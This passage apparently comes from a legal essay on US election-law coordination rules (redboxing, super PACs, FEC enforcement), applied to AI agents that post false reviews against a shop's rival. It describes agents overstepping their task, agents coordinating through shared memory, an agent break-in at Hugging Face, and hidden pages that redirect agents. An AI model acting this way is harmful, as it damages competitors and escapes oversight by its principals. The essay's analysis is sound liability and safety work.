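*Coordination in Plain Sight* (2024), by the political scientist Gabriel Foy-Sutherland and Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, is the main attempt to measure the practice. They searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for redboxes from the 2022 election. They found 429, from 240 candidates in 130 House and Senate races, according to *Check the (Red) Box*, a newsletter article about the study.

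The study also found that super PACs often spent hundreds of times more on candidates who used redboxes than on those who didn't. The Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Need to Know that “Redboxing” Remains a Widespread Problem* describes this as a correlation, and it doesn't show that redboxes caused the extra spending. Super PACs put their money into close races, where candidates also have the most reason to publish a redbox. Much of the gap might therefore exist even if nobody read the redboxes.

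Redboxing was still common in 2026. NOTUS found it on the websites of more than a dozen Democratic candidates in the closest congressional races and of at least one Republican. James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas who often criticised billionaire donors, wanted voters to hear that he would cap insulin costs and that he opposed "puppet politicians". A super PAC funded mainly by the billionaire Reid Hoffman spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on an advertisement that made both points and repeated the phrase "puppet politicians". Five other Democrats took down their pages after NOTUS asked about them. They may have done so out of embarrassment, so the removals don't show that the pages were illegal.

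Some campaigns also post silent footage of the candidate meeting voters or walking through a factory, which super PACs then put in their advertisements. Under a separate regulation, paying to republish campaign material counts as a contribution even without any other contact with the campaign. But according to the Campaign Legal Center, the FEC has let candidates' footage fill up to half of an advertisement. Three commissioners have since argued that the regulation is unlawful when there is no other coordination.

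### Advice from the super PAC

Super PACs can also send public messages to campaigns. Bailey uses "reverse redboxing" for arrangements in which a super PAC publicly advises a campaign and takes over work the campaign would normally do. The super PAC typically forms shortly before the candidate announces, starts with a large sum from one source and supports only that candidate.

JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign in Ohio is a clear example. Before Vance announced his candidacy, the billionaire Peter Thiel gave $10 million to a super PAC called Protect Ohio Values. The PAC recruited staff who later joined the campaign, filmed launch videos and commissioned polls. It published the results on the blogging site Medium, where Vance appeared as "JV". The page was public, but the staff of his rival Josh Mandel found it only a few months before the primary, and the press learned of it days before the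 vote.

In February 2022, the super PAC posted a script that it wanted Vance to read to the camera. In the script, he would link drugs coming over the border to his mother's addiction, call the issue personal and end with a line about children losing their mothers. The post added that a super PAC couldn't make such an advertisement itself. In April, Vance's campaign released an advertisement in which he said to the camera that he had nearly lost his mother to drugs from across the border, that the issue was personal and that "no child should grow up an orphan".

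The FEC's test for coordinated communications covers advertisements that somebody other than the candidate pays for, so it doesn't fit this exchange. Vance's campaign paid for this advertisement itself. The super PAC's polling advice benefited him, but it wasn't an advertisement. A more general regulation covers other kinds of coordinated spending, but the Campaign Legal Center says the FEC rarely uses it.

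Ron DeSantis's 2024 presidential campaign took this division of labour further. His super PAC, Never Back Down, organised supporters in early-voting states, helped pay for his flights and advised him before a debate through posts on its consultants' website. Bailey calculates from its filings that it spent about $89 million on operations and $38 million on independent advertising. A test designed for advertisements will not cover most of what such a super PAC does.

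### Plans made before the race

The coordination rules restrict dealings with "a candidate", and a politician generally becomes one only after raising or spending $5,000. Bailey argues that until then, the politician can discuss almost anything with a future super PAC, including who will do which jobs and how they will communicate once the campaign starts. The super PAC therefore already has its instructions when the politician announces her candidacy.

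Jeb Bush seems to have delayed announcing his 2016 presidential campaign for months while he raised money for Right to Rise, a super PAC that the Campaign Legal Center says he helped to set up and control. In April 2015, guests at one Miami event had to give at least $50,000, and the invitation promised them briefings with "the Governor and our team". The small print said the super PAC's spending was independent. Right to Rise eventually spent more than $83 million supporting Bush.

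Politicians who are still deciding whether to run must pay for activities such as exploratory travel with money that complies with the limits for candidates. The FEC has also treated contacts before an announcement as possible evidence of coordination, as in a case about John Kasich. But candidates can still help super PACs raise money after they announce, because the FEC allows them to appear as featured guests at super PAC events.

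### Allies and shared suppliers

A candidate can leave a super PAC to someone who knows her well enough not to need instructions. Jesse Benton, who ran a super PAC for Rand Paul's 2016 presidential campaign, was related to Paul by marriage. Taylor Budowich, Donald Trump's longtime spokesman, organised Trump's main super PAC for 2024. The manager of Ron DeSantis's re-election campaign chose the leaders of the super PAC Never Back Down, then became DeSantis's first presidential campaign manager.

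The FEC examines advertisements one at a time, so it may find nothing wrong with any of them even if the ally bases the whole operation on what he knows about the candidate. The 120-day rule on former employees covers some such allies, but not a brother or an old friend who was never on the payroll.

Shared vendors are harder to judge, because campaigns have ordinary reasons to hire the same specialists as their allies. According to Common Dreams (2021), the study *Dual Agents* found that shared vendors received $771.4 million from candidates and parties and $628.2 million from super PACs and other outside groups in the 2018 and 2020 elections. Those figures show how much business the vendors did, but not whether they passed on any secrets.

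The best-known allegations concern the National Rifle Association (NRA). Over three elections, it spent about $35 million supporting seven federal candidates, including Trump. A company called National Media placed the NRA's advertisements under the name Red Eagle Media and the candidates' under the name American Media & Advocacy Group. Public records indicated that at least four employees had placed advertisements for both the NRA and the candidates, sometimes to run during the same programmes.

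National Media produced a written firewall policy, but it didn't cover managers or administrative staff. Two Republican commissioners, Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor, still thought the policy was sufficient. They also suggested that the employees who worked for both sides didn't have information material to the NRA's decisions.

The second argument has some force, because the complaint relied on public records of when candidates' advertisements would run, and the NRA could have consulted similar records without asking National Media. But that doesn't excuse the gap in the firewall, because a manager who supervised both accounts could have passed on plans that weren't in any public record. Only an investigation was likely to reveal whether one had. The Campaign Legal Center says the FEC routinely accepts the existence of a firewall without checking whether anyone followed it. The Freedom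 to Vote Act, a bill in Congress, would have required a copy of the policy and sworn statements from employees that they had complied.

The Center isn't neutral in this dispute. Its affiliate sued the NRA on behalf of Giffords, a gun-safety group, and the case was still pending when the report came out.

### The internet exemption

Correct the Record, a super PAC supporting Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election, openly cooperated with her campaign. It announced in 2015 that this was legal because it would post its material online for free. A 2006 FEC rule excluded most internet content from the definition of a "public communication" unless somebody paid to place it on another person's website. The FEC meant the exemption to leave ordinary people free to discuss politics online.

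The super PAC spent millions of dollars, much of it on salaries, research, polling and other costs of running a political organisation. After the Center complained, the commissioners split evenly over whether to investigate, and the FEC dismissed the case. The commissioners who opposed an investigation argued that the exemption also covered the costs of producing free online material.

In July 2024, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the dismissal was contrary to law. A super PAC can't treat its general expenses as exempt just because some of the work ends up in a free post. Otherwise, a group could pay for a candidate's polling, research and video studio, and exempt all of it by publishing a little of the result on social media. The decision narrowed this loophole but left the free posts exempt. It came eight years after the election and didn't itself penalise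 anyone.

### The cases that got furthest

An FEC complaint has to pass several votes before anyone pays a penalty. The commissioners must first find "reason to believe" that a violation may have occurred, which allows an investigation. They then decide whether there is probable cause, and normally try to negotiate a settlement before going to court. Each decision to proceed requires four votes, and no party may hold more than three of the commission's six seats.

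In a May 2019 letter, the FEC told Congress that since *Citizens United* it had only once found reason to believe someone had violated the coordination regulations, and that it had then decided the violation wasn't worth pursuing. It had never found probable cause in such a case or negotiated a settlement before that stage.

The Kasich case got past the first vote, also in 2019. New Day for America, a super PAC, had paid for Kasich to travel and speak before he announced his 2016 presidential campaign. It had also filmed him and later used the footage in its advertisements. The FEC found reason to believe that he and the super PAC had coordinated. It then went more than a year without a quorum, the at least four commissioners it needs to make such decisions. By the next vote, the five-year limit on seeking penalties had passed, and three commissioners voted to dismiss the case for that reason.

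That result shows that a respondent can benefit from delay even after the FEC has decided there is something to investigate. It is not evidence either way on whether Kasich broke the law.

In a 2021 settlement with the FEC, American Media, then the parent company of the *National Enquirer*, agreed to pay a $187,500 penalty. It had agreed to help Trump's 2016 campaign by buying the rights to a damaging story and not publishing it. The case doesn't contradict the Center's count, because there was no advertisement to test and the FEC applied its general rule on coordinated spending instead. Most of the facts came from a Justice Department criminal investigation, so the FEC didn't have to discover the deal itself.

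Prosecutors had already won a conviction in a case with stronger evidence. In 2012, Tyler Harber managed a Republican's campaign for Congress in Virginia while secretly helping to run a super PAC that spent $325,000 on advertisements against the candidate's opponent. He used a false name to hide his role and lied to FBI agents. He pleaded guilty in 2015 and was sentenced to two years in prison. The Justice Department called it the first criminal prosecution of its kind.

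Harber's case was unusually simple, because the same man worked on both sides and admitted knowing it was illegal. A careful consultant could give a super PAC much of the same help by posting a redbox.

The FEC refused to investigate True the Vote, a Texas-based group, even though much of the evidence was public. Before Georgia's Senate runoffs in January 2021, the group announced that it was working in "partnership" with the state Republican Party, at the party's request. It offered to check signatures and monitor ballot drop boxes, and it challenged the eligibility of more than 360,000 voters. In a private email, the group told a donor that Republicans had asked whether it would "play" in the runoff.

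The FEC refused to investigate True the Vote, accepting that the group was trying to influence how officials ran the election, not who won it. A federal judge rejected that explanation in September 2023 and called the refusal "arbitrary and capricious". The judge found that the group's own statements gave the FEC clear reason to believe the group had coordinated with the party. The ruling was about whether to investigate, so it didn't establish that True the Vote had broken the law.

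The Center's count stops in late 2023, about a year and a half before the FEC again lost the power to penalise anyone. After several commissioners had left and Trump had fired Weintraub, the agency couldn't approve enforcement actions for 19 months from April 2025, a period that included most of the 2026 midterm campaign. By autumn 2026, it had only two commissioners, both Democrats.

Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, puts the backlog at more than 300 enforcement matters, with about a third approaching the five-year limit. Those cases could soon end as Kasich's did. On December 7, 2026, the Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the commission back to four members. A case needs four votes to proceed, so the two Republicans and two Democrats would all have to agree each time.

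### Why there are so few findings

The narrow rules explain why redboxing goes unpunished. A new majority of commissioners could investigate every redbox and still find no violation unless they changed the FEC's reading of what counts as a request. They would have the same difficulty with a super PAC run by a candidate's brother, since the rules don't treat family ties as coordination.

Sean Cooksey, one of the Republican commissioners who took part in the Twitter decision, defends this result. He told NOTUS that redboxing is legal and no threat to democracy, and that free speech is fundamental to democratic government. A candidate has an obvious right to tell the public what she thinks voters should hear about her opponent. It is less clear why that right should protect a list of postcodes where an ally should advertise, but the FEC would need a rule that distinguishes between the two.

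The demand for proof matters more when the rules do cover the alleged conduct. Under FEC policy, a complaint needs only to credibly allege that a significant violation may have occurred. The Campaign Legal Center says that in practice, commissioners often expect complainants to prove the violation before an investigation starts. That can be nearly impossible, because the proof is usually in private messages that only an investigation could obtain. The commissioners have some reason for caution, since an investigation can be expensive and intrusive for a group that has only exercised its right to speak. But in the True the Vote case, the group itself had announced the partnership.

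Tied votes are a separate problem. If three FEC commissioners vote to investigate and three vote against, the case goes no further, however good the evidence is. Bailey says both parties quickly adopt practices that the FEC fails to stop, and gives an example from 2024. The Democrats' Senate campaign committee complained about how Republicans were paying for advertisements through joint fundraising committees. The commissioners split along party lines, and the Democrats then committed to using the same method. Their spokesman said they didn't want to "operate at a disadvantage".

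Some coordination probably never reaches the FEC. A candidate can telephone an ally or use an encrypted messaging app, and nobody else will know unless one of them discloses it. Changing the commissioners or the standard of proof would do little about violations that nobody reports.

The FEC may also find few violations because campaigns commit few. Their lawyers know the rules, and a campaign that can legally post its advertising plans has little reason to risk a secret phone call. The Campaign Legal Center itself suggests this as one reason direct coordination seems to be disappearing, although it thinks concealment is more likely than complete innocence. If campaigns do mostly comply, the rules may be preventing private conversations even though they fail to keep super PACs independent.

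We can't tell from the count alone how much each of these causes contributes. The court rulings on Correct the Record and True the Vote are better evidence that lawful conduct isn't the whole explanation, because in both cases judges found that the FEC had dismissed a complaint for legally inadequate reasons. But we can't tell from two cases how many other complaints deserved an investigation.

### States and cities with stricter rules

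Some states have moved closer to judging the relationship between a candidate and an outside group. In New York, a group's spending counts as coordinated if the candidate helped create the group or raised money for it in the previous two years. New York's restriction on shared vendors and former employees also lasts two years, compared with 120 days under federal rules. Bush's work for Right to Rise would have been much harder to call independent under New York's rules.

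California presumes coordination in several situations, including when a group shares a vendor with the candidate or employs her former staff. The group can rebut the presumption with evidence. This addresses one weakness in the federal system, where a complainant usually has only the finished advertisement, while the group has its own contracts, emails and drafts.

Philadelphia's ethics board adopted a rule specifically against redboxing in September 2022, and Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has enacted a similar one. Under the county's ordinance, a public message counts as an instruction to an outside group if it suggests both that voters should learn something and how to present it to them. Phrases such as "voters need to see" can show the second part. If the group spends money based on the instruction, that spending is coordinated unless the group can show that it had an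 independent reason for the advertisement, for example with documents proving that it planned the advertisement before the request appeared.

Brownley's message would probably meet both parts of that definition, because it specified what women voters needed to see and where they should see it. Center Forward Committee would then have had to produce evidence that it had planned its advertisement independently. The federal rule did not require anyone to ask for that evidence.

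Bailey worries that such rules could catch ordinary speech. If a candidate tells a reporter that "Mississippians need to know" about her opponent's vote against funding for state parks, a group that later runs ads about the vote might seem to be following instructions. The example isn't very strong, because her answer doesn't suggest how anyone should present the information, and the group could show that it had its own reasons for the ads. But small groups may not keep the records to prove this, and some might stay silent to avoid the risk.

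The objection is much stronger for reverse redboxing. Suppose a city reversed the rule, so that candidates had to prove they weren't following a super PAC's advice. A hostile super PAC could post a suggestion that a candidate talk about small businesses. If she did, she would have to prove she had already planned to. Bailey points out that any interest group could use such a rule to stop candidates from discussing its favourite subjects.

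The case for the two Pennsylvania rules so far rests more on predictions than on results. Sharma expected a ban on familiar signals to disrupt communication only until campaigns invented new ones. Foy-Sutherland and Ghosh were more hopeful about making groups prove their independence, since a new code wouldn't help a group that had no records of its own planning. Neither rule would do much about private messages, which don't appear on a public page where anyone could compare them with the advertisement.

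Bailey would prefer to make super PACs less useful by removing the limits on gifts to candidates or by letting parties coordinate freely with candidates. The Supreme Court allowed such coordination in June 2026. In August, NOTUS still found redboxes for outside groups on the websites of candidates and both parties' House campaign committees. Two months is too little time to judge the decision's effect, but parties must still raise money under contribution limits, while a super PAC can take $10 million from one donor.

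## The coordination test applied to AI agents

The shop owner in variant D publishes her wish and leaves other people's AI agents to act on it, much as a candidate does with a redbox. Nobody seems to have applied election law's coordination test to AI agents. Legal scholars have mostly used agency law instead. The closest work is by Yao, who relies partly on a tort rule that makes people liable when they act on a common design. Applying the federal election rules to AI agents is therefore untested, and a court might read them differently.

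In this comparison, the owner is the candidate, the AI agent is her rich supporter, and the false reviews are his advertisements. An advertisement is coordinated only if someone other than the candidate pays for it, because one that she buys is her own. The owner pays for her AI agent, so the test would never cover its reviews. But the test's rules about conduct are still worth trying, because they deal with how one party's wishes reach another.

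### A counterpart for each rule

| Election rule | Counterpart for AI agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request or suggestion | A prompt, or feedback on earlier work | The owner tells her AI agent that the rival could do with some bad reviews |
| Assent to a supporter's suggestion | Approval of a plan that the AI agent proposes | She clicks "approve" on a list of draft reviews |
| Material involvement | Permissions and budgets | She pays for extra accounts and chooses when the AI agent will post from them |
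| Substantial discussion | Mail and memory that the AI agent can read | It finds her complaints to her sister |
| Common vendor | One model or memory store serving several principals | The assistant firm's AI agents for two shops save notes in the same place |
| Former employee | Memory kept from an earlier client | An AI agent moves to another shop and still has the owner's complaints on file |
| Firewall | Separation of clients' data | The firm gives each shop's AI agent a store that no other can open |

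A prompt is the easiest match for a request because a request must go to a select audience, and a prompt usually has an audience of one. The FEC's examples of select audiences in the Federal Register include the users of an intranet and the guests at an invitation-only dinner.

Assent is harder to judge. The FEC included it so that people couldn't avoid the rule through "implicit understandings". It said that a candidate can avoid coordination by rejecting a supporter's suggestion, and it did not accept that merely informing her of his plans counts as coordination. It left doubtful cases, such as silence, to be decided on their facts. Silence should count for more when the owner runs the AI agent, because she can stop it, while a candidate who ignores a super PAC's letter can't stop its advertisements. An owner who ignores a notice that her agent will post twenty reviews tonight could have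 prevented them with a click.

Permissions are often too general to count as material involvement. Letting an AI agent use a web browser, for instance, doesn't decide the content, audience or timing of anything. But in the FEC's example, a candidate who helps decide the content or timing of a ten-part advertising campaign has coordinated all ten parts, even without working on each advertisement. By the same reasoning, an owner who approved a plan to attack the rival through reviews couldn't escape responsibility by showing that she never read them. This matters more for AI agents than for clerks, because an AI agent can turn one approval into thousands of posts.

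An AI agent that reads old messages in the mailbox isn't having a discussion with their author, because the FEC defines a discussion as an interactive exchange. The FEC's example of material involvement is a better comparison. If a candidate's staffer delivers the candidate's latest poll to a supporter and leaves without speaking, there has been no discussion, but the candidate is materially involved if the poll influences the supporter's choice of audience.

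The rules on vendors and former employees carry over well to AI agents because they depend on where the information goes. The FEC expected some vendors to reorganise or replace their staff to get round the rule, and wrote it to cover them. A firm that switched its AI assistant to a new model but kept the old memory store would be in the same position. The 120-day limit makes less sense for AI agents, since a stored file lasts until somebody deletes it. A better rule would apply for as long as the file exists.

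### Whether AI agents need contact

The coordination test assumes that people who work together leave some trace of contact, such as a request, a conversation or a leak. Three experiments suggest that AI agents may need much less contact to coordinate.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, ran four copies of a model at a time and gave each a short arithmetic task. Two of the four were partners, though they didn't know it. In one run, one partner saw only the number 861298 and the other saw only 659838. Each had to add up the digits of its own number and report the product of the two sums. They had no way to send messages, and their instructions didn't mention other agents. They could save notes in what the instructions described as a store attached to their workspace, and all four copies were using the same store.

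In that run, the partners saved their sums, 34 and 39, in the store. When they checked it again, they found each other's notes, and both submitted the right answer, 1,326. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine models, and one of them rebuilt it from a written protocol without seeing the original system. The counts below exclude runs that failed for technical reasons.

| Model | Runs in which an agent read another's note | The same in the replication | Original runs in which both partners were right |
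|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | too few usable runs | 34 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 |
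| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Some of the reads were accidents, such as when two agents saved different results under the same name. The last column is better evidence that the notes were useful, because neither partner could work out the answer alone.

A follow-up confirmed that the shared store made the difference. When each GPT-6 Astra agent had a private store that looked exactly like the shared one, the number of runs in which both partners were right fell from 49 of 50 to none, and from 47 to none in the replication. In another version, the researchers kept the store shared but deleted "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions. The agents then read each other's notes in only 1 run of 50. They had checked the store at the start, when it was empty, but not after their partners had written in it.

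The models that rarely coordinated mostly didn't save their results. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved its results in the original 100 runs, but when the researchers put the partner's number in the store beforehand, it found and used the number in all 50 runs. Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that the safeguard is separation, not a model's reticence.

The agents probably weren't trying to communicate. GPT-6 Astra saved its result in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private, which looks more like keeping notes than sending messages. In the original lab's main runs, 381 partners read another agent's note, but only 21 of them had mentioned anyone else in their recorded reasoning. The study used simple sums and copies of a single model, and the tasks supplied obvious names for the notes, so agents doing messier work might find each other's notes less often. But agents have also found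 one another outside the lab. In July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did this through a shared cache of software packages, which they turned into a message board.

These instructions and logs contain no request, agreement or discussion, although information plainly passed between the partners. The common vendor rule could still apply, because it requires only that a vendor use or convey the information. Suppose the owner's AI agent saves a note that she wants the rival's rating to fall. Another shop's AI agent, run by the same assistant firm, finds the note and posts false reviews. Under the election rule, the other shop would have coordinated with the owner, but she wouldn't be treated as having accepted its help unless she was otherwise involved. That is sensible for her, since she didn't choose where the firm kept its notes. Letting the firm escape responsibility would be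 less sensible, but the election rule applies mainly to the spender, which here is the other shop.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents without even shared notes. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, while the other 40 played ordinary users modelled on real Twitter accounts. In one version, the ten knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy.

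| What the ten influence agents had | Share of their re-shares that went to each other's posts | Share of possible links between them that existed | Share of original posts with the hashtag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common goal | 82% | 74% | 42% |
| A goal and a list of teammates | 96% | 89% | 47% |
| A goal, a list and regular meetings | 94% | 89% | 54% |

If the agents had re-shared at random, only about 18% of their re-shares would have gone to teammates. A common goal was therefore enough to produce most of the mutual support, and knowing the teammates' names added nearly all the rest. The meetings helped somewhat more with spreading the hashtag. Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times. The hashtag may also have identified teammates, since only the ten influence agents knew it at the start and anyone who posted it early was probably on the same side.

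Even in the first version, the agents could read one another's posts. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested copies of a model that couldn't see anything the others did. They asked 16 models and 301 people questions with many possible answers, such as naming any city in the world. Two independent copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When the instructions rewarded matching answers, copies matched 72% of the time and people 31%. Without that reward, even different models gave the same answer 36% of the time. The researchers collected the answers in November 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

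AI agents seem to need contact with each other only when they need each other's private information. The partners with the arithmetic tasks each needed a number that only the other had, so they failed without a shared store. The influence agents needed no private information to promote a hashtag. Lowering a rival's rating is more like promoting the hashtag, since the rival's name and star rating are on a public page. If the owners of several shops give copies of the same model the goal of climbing the ranking, the copies might choose the same rival and the same dishonest method without receiving any messages.

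Coordination is also harder to prove when the agents are copies of the same model. Two human consultants who produce nearly identical attacks in the same week would be suspected of coordinating, but two copies of a model may produce similar attacks simply because they are copies.

### The five variants under the test

In variant A, the owner would not be responsible under the coordination test. She asked for a better ranking, which isn't a request for reviews, and the FEC requires specific facts to show a request. She had no part in choosing the target or the wording, and the AI agent found the rival in a public table. By contrast, an employer would probably answer for a clerk who did the same thing.

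Variant B could be decided either way. The AI agent learned what its principal wanted from private messages, and she had given it access to the mailbox. That resembles a candidate's staffer dropping off a poll with a supporter. She didn't have to foresee the reviews, since coordination requires no agreement. The rival also wouldn't have to prove that the AI agent would have left it alone without the messages. The FEC rejected that requirement as too intrusive and too hard to meet, and decided it was enough that the information was important or had some influence.

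In the FEC's examples, however, the candidate shares the information on purpose. In one, she reads that a group is planning advertisements for her and faxes it her own advertising schedule, hoping the group will plan around it. The shop owner was writing to her sister, and may have given the AI agent access to her mailbox only so that it could find invoices. She is more like a candidate who lends a supporter her office for an afternoon and leaves a poll on the desk. A court could reasonably hesitate to call that involvement in the supporter's advertisements. It should hesitate less if the shop owner told the AI agent to read everything and learn how she thinks.

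In variant C, her praise does not make the first twenty reviews coordinated, because a request or discussion has to come before the advertisement and election law has no equivalent of ratification here. Her praise would still count as a suggestion for the twenty-first review, and the FEC treats approval of a supporter's plans as material involvement. The rival might also argue that the first twenty reviews reach new readers every day. If a candidate saw an advertisement on Monday and asked the supporter to keep running it, he would be coordinating the showings from Tuesday onwards. An owner who told her AI agent to leave the reviews up would be in a similar position.

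Variant D is redboxing addressed to machines, and the coordination test doesn't cover it at all. The FEC doesn't count a request on a public web page. The exception for publicly available information would also protect her from a claim of material involvement, even if her own AI agent read the page. This is backwards for a rule about responsibility, because she might answer for a complaint she sent privately to her sister but not for the same complaint if she published it.

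AI agents make this gap larger. Redboxes work only if super PAC staff keep checking candidates' websites, but software can read thousands of pages and doesn't need a red border to find the right one. An owner could also put her wish in a file that AI agents read but browsers never display. The FEC's interpretation would still protect her, because anybody could technically open the file. If she protected the file with a password and gave the password to ten AI agents, her wish would become a request to a select audience.

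A stranger's AI agent may act on such a page because its principal also competes with the rival and the page gives the agent a useful idea. Or the page may trick the agent into treating the owner's words as instructions from its own principal. In that case, the comparison with a political supporter fails, because the stranger never chose to help the owner. The owner would be closer to someone who commits a crime through an innocent agent.

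The written policy in variant E is not a firewall, although both are documents. A firewall under the eCFR text has to stop information from flowing, and forbidding false reviews doesn't keep the AI agent from learning about her grudge. The policy does show that she didn't request the reviews, but if giving the AI agent access to her mailbox was material involvement in variant B, it would be here too. A real firewall would have kept the AI agent out of her personal messages, making variant E close to variant A.

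### Agents with no independence to protect

The test would excuse the owner in variants A and D and leave variants B and E in doubt. These are strange results for software she runs herself, and they come from a rule that has a different purpose.

Election law protects the supporter, a citizen with his own opinions and a constitutional right to spend money publishing them, even if the candidate welcomes it. An overly broad coordination test would silence him. The owner's AI agent has no such claim against her. She can change its goal, take away its accounts or switch it off, and nobody would say she had censored it. She has her own free speech rights when she uses it, but they give her little justification for publishing lies about a competitor's goods.

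The Supreme Court's two reasons for trusting independent spending don't apply to AI agents either. The first is that spending helps a candidate less when it isn't coordinated with the campaign, but a false review helps the owner as much if the agent invented it as if she dictated it. The second is that independence reduces the risk of a corrupt bargain, but the agent isn't seeking a favour from the owner, so there is no such risk to reduce.

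The rules also have different purposes. A supporter's advertisement is usually lawful, and coordination only determines whether it counts towards the cap on gifts to the candidate. No cap limits the help a shop owner can accept, and the twenty reviews are unlawful whoever thought of them, so the only question is who should answer for them.

Election law is therefore a better model for AI agents that the principal doesn't control, and vicarious liability is a better model for those she does. Asking how an AI agent found out what the owner wanted makes little sense when she has the right to direct it, but it may be the only fair way to connect her to the reviews when she doesn't.

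Some arrangements fall in between. Suppose a marketing firm runs its own AI agents for fifty shops and lets each owner choose only a goal. An owner has too little control for the agents to be treated like her employees. But if she writes to the firm that she would love to see a rival's rating sink, a rule based on requests and material involvement would cover her contribution.

Both models may be necessary when AI agents deal with each other. Suppose the owner's AI agent emails ten other shops' AI agents and suggests that they all give the rival one-star reviews. A candidate answers for her agents' requests, but according to the FEC guidance page *Coordinated communications*, an agent must have actual authorisation, express or implied, from a specific principal. The owner's goal of a higher ranking might not authorise those emails. A court could avoid this problem by first treating the emails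 as the owner's because she runs the AI agent that sent them. It could then ask whether they amounted to a request that the other shops' agents acted on.

### Borrowing the test without its gaps

If a legislature adapts the coordination test for AI agents, it should drop the exception for public signals. The exception protects candidates who speak to voters and groups that listen to them, and a shop owner who tells AI agents whom to attack does neither. But dropping it shouldn't turn every public complaint into a request. A customer who writes that a shop deserves one star hasn't asked strangers' AI agents to post fake reviews. Allegheny County's rule on redboxing is a useful model because it depends on whether a public signal suggests how to present a message as well as what the message should be. For AI agents, details that only software would read or need, such as a target's account number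 or a preferred posting schedule, could similarly help distinguish a request from a complaint.

A firewall should get no credit until someone has tested it, which the Campaign Legal Center says the FEC tends not to do. The shared-memory experiment shows the risk of relying on descriptions. Each agent's instructions described the shared memory as part of that agent's own workspace. A firm could write the same thing in a policy in good faith while every client's AI agent was reading the others' notes.

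Testing software for leaks is fairly easy. A firm could plant a harmless invented fact in one shop's data and see whether another shop's AI agent ever uses it. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving agents separate storage unless sharing is intended, and logging who wrote each entry, so that a computer can flag any agent that reads another's work. But agents with separate data can still be copies of the same model, and even a perfect firewall wouldn't stop two copies from independently choosing the same rival. A firewall should therefore count only as evidence that no information leaked.

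A rule for AI agents also shouldn't depend on finding a message, since AI agents can cooperate without knowing they have partners. The FEC's fax example shows how a rule could rely on other evidence. Suppose the group admits that it received the candidate's schedule but says only that its plans were in flux at the time. The FEC would infer that she influenced the timing because the group had her schedule and its advertisements fitted around it.

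A court could similarly infer that an AI agent used the owner's complaints if it opened them shortly before choosing the rival and had done nothing about that shop until then. The court would need to be more careful than the FEC about treating a match between the complaints and the target as evidence. If fresh copies of the same model, given the same goal but no complaints, usually attack the same shop, the choice of target is weak evidence that the agent acted on her wishes. That result would help an owner whose agent would have attacked the shop ranked above hers anyway, and it would strengthen the case against the firm that sold her the agent.

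## Choosing a liability rule and a burden of proof

A legislature deciding who answers for the twenty false reviews would have to specify what the rival must prove and which defenses the shop owner may raise. US lawyers haven't agreed on this, and in June 2026 advisers to the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* were still working from a draft.

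The table compares four possible rules, starting with the one that favours the owner most. All of them assume that the reviews would have been unlawful if a person had posted them.

| Rule | What the rival proves | What defence the owner has left | Who bears harm that nobody could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for instructions | She told the AI agent to post false reviews | She gave no such instruction | The rival |
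| Negligence | She set up or supervised the AI agent carelessly, which caused the loss | She took reasonable care | The rival |
| Rebuttable presumption | The AI agent was working for her, and the reviews were connected with its task | Proof that she neither wanted nor tolerated such reviews | The owner, unless she can produce that proof |
| Strict liability | The AI agent was working for her, and the reviews served her purpose | The reviews served somebody else's purpose | The owner, if the act served her purpose |

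If principals answer only for instructions, everybody can tell in advance what they are responsible for. The owner would owe nothing for the first twenty reviews in any of the five variants, because she never told her AI agent to post them. But a principal could escape liability by conveying a wish without giving an order, and the dice experiments suggest that many people would do so.

Under a negligence rule, the court would look at the goal she chose, the access she gave the AI agent and whether she checked its work. Her complaints in variant B would matter only if a careful shopkeeper would have kept them away from an agent with a sales target. California's AB 316 leaves this rule in place. Abungu (2026) expects developers and operators to argue that they took reasonable care and could never have imagined the harm.

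In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises them to document how they control the risks. The firm that sold the AI agent is more likely to have such documents than a small shop owner who uses it.

A rebuttable presumption moves the burden of proof to the person who knows more about how the AI agent was set up. Once the rival showed that the reviews were connected to the agent's task, the court would treat them as the owner's unless she proved otherwise. She can hardly prove what she privately felt about the rival, so the law should let her rely on what she did. For example, she could show that she had kept the agent out of her personal messages, or had deleted the reviews as soon as she found them.

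That evidence might be enough in variant A. In variant B, she would also have to explain why the AI agent could read her complaints, and in variant C she would probably lose because of her praise. In variant E, a policy she had never tested should count for little. In variant D, if a stranger's AI agent had read her public post, the presumption would apply to the stranger, not to her. The rival would need a separate rule about requests, such as the adapted coordination test.

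Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide whether the owner took enough care. She would pay in variants A, B, C and E, much as she would if a clerk had done the same thing. "Purpose" would have to mean the goal she set or an interest of hers that the act advanced, so that the court needn't decide what the AI agent intended. She wouldn't pay if a third shop, for its own benefit, had planted a hidden instruction that turned her agent against the rival.

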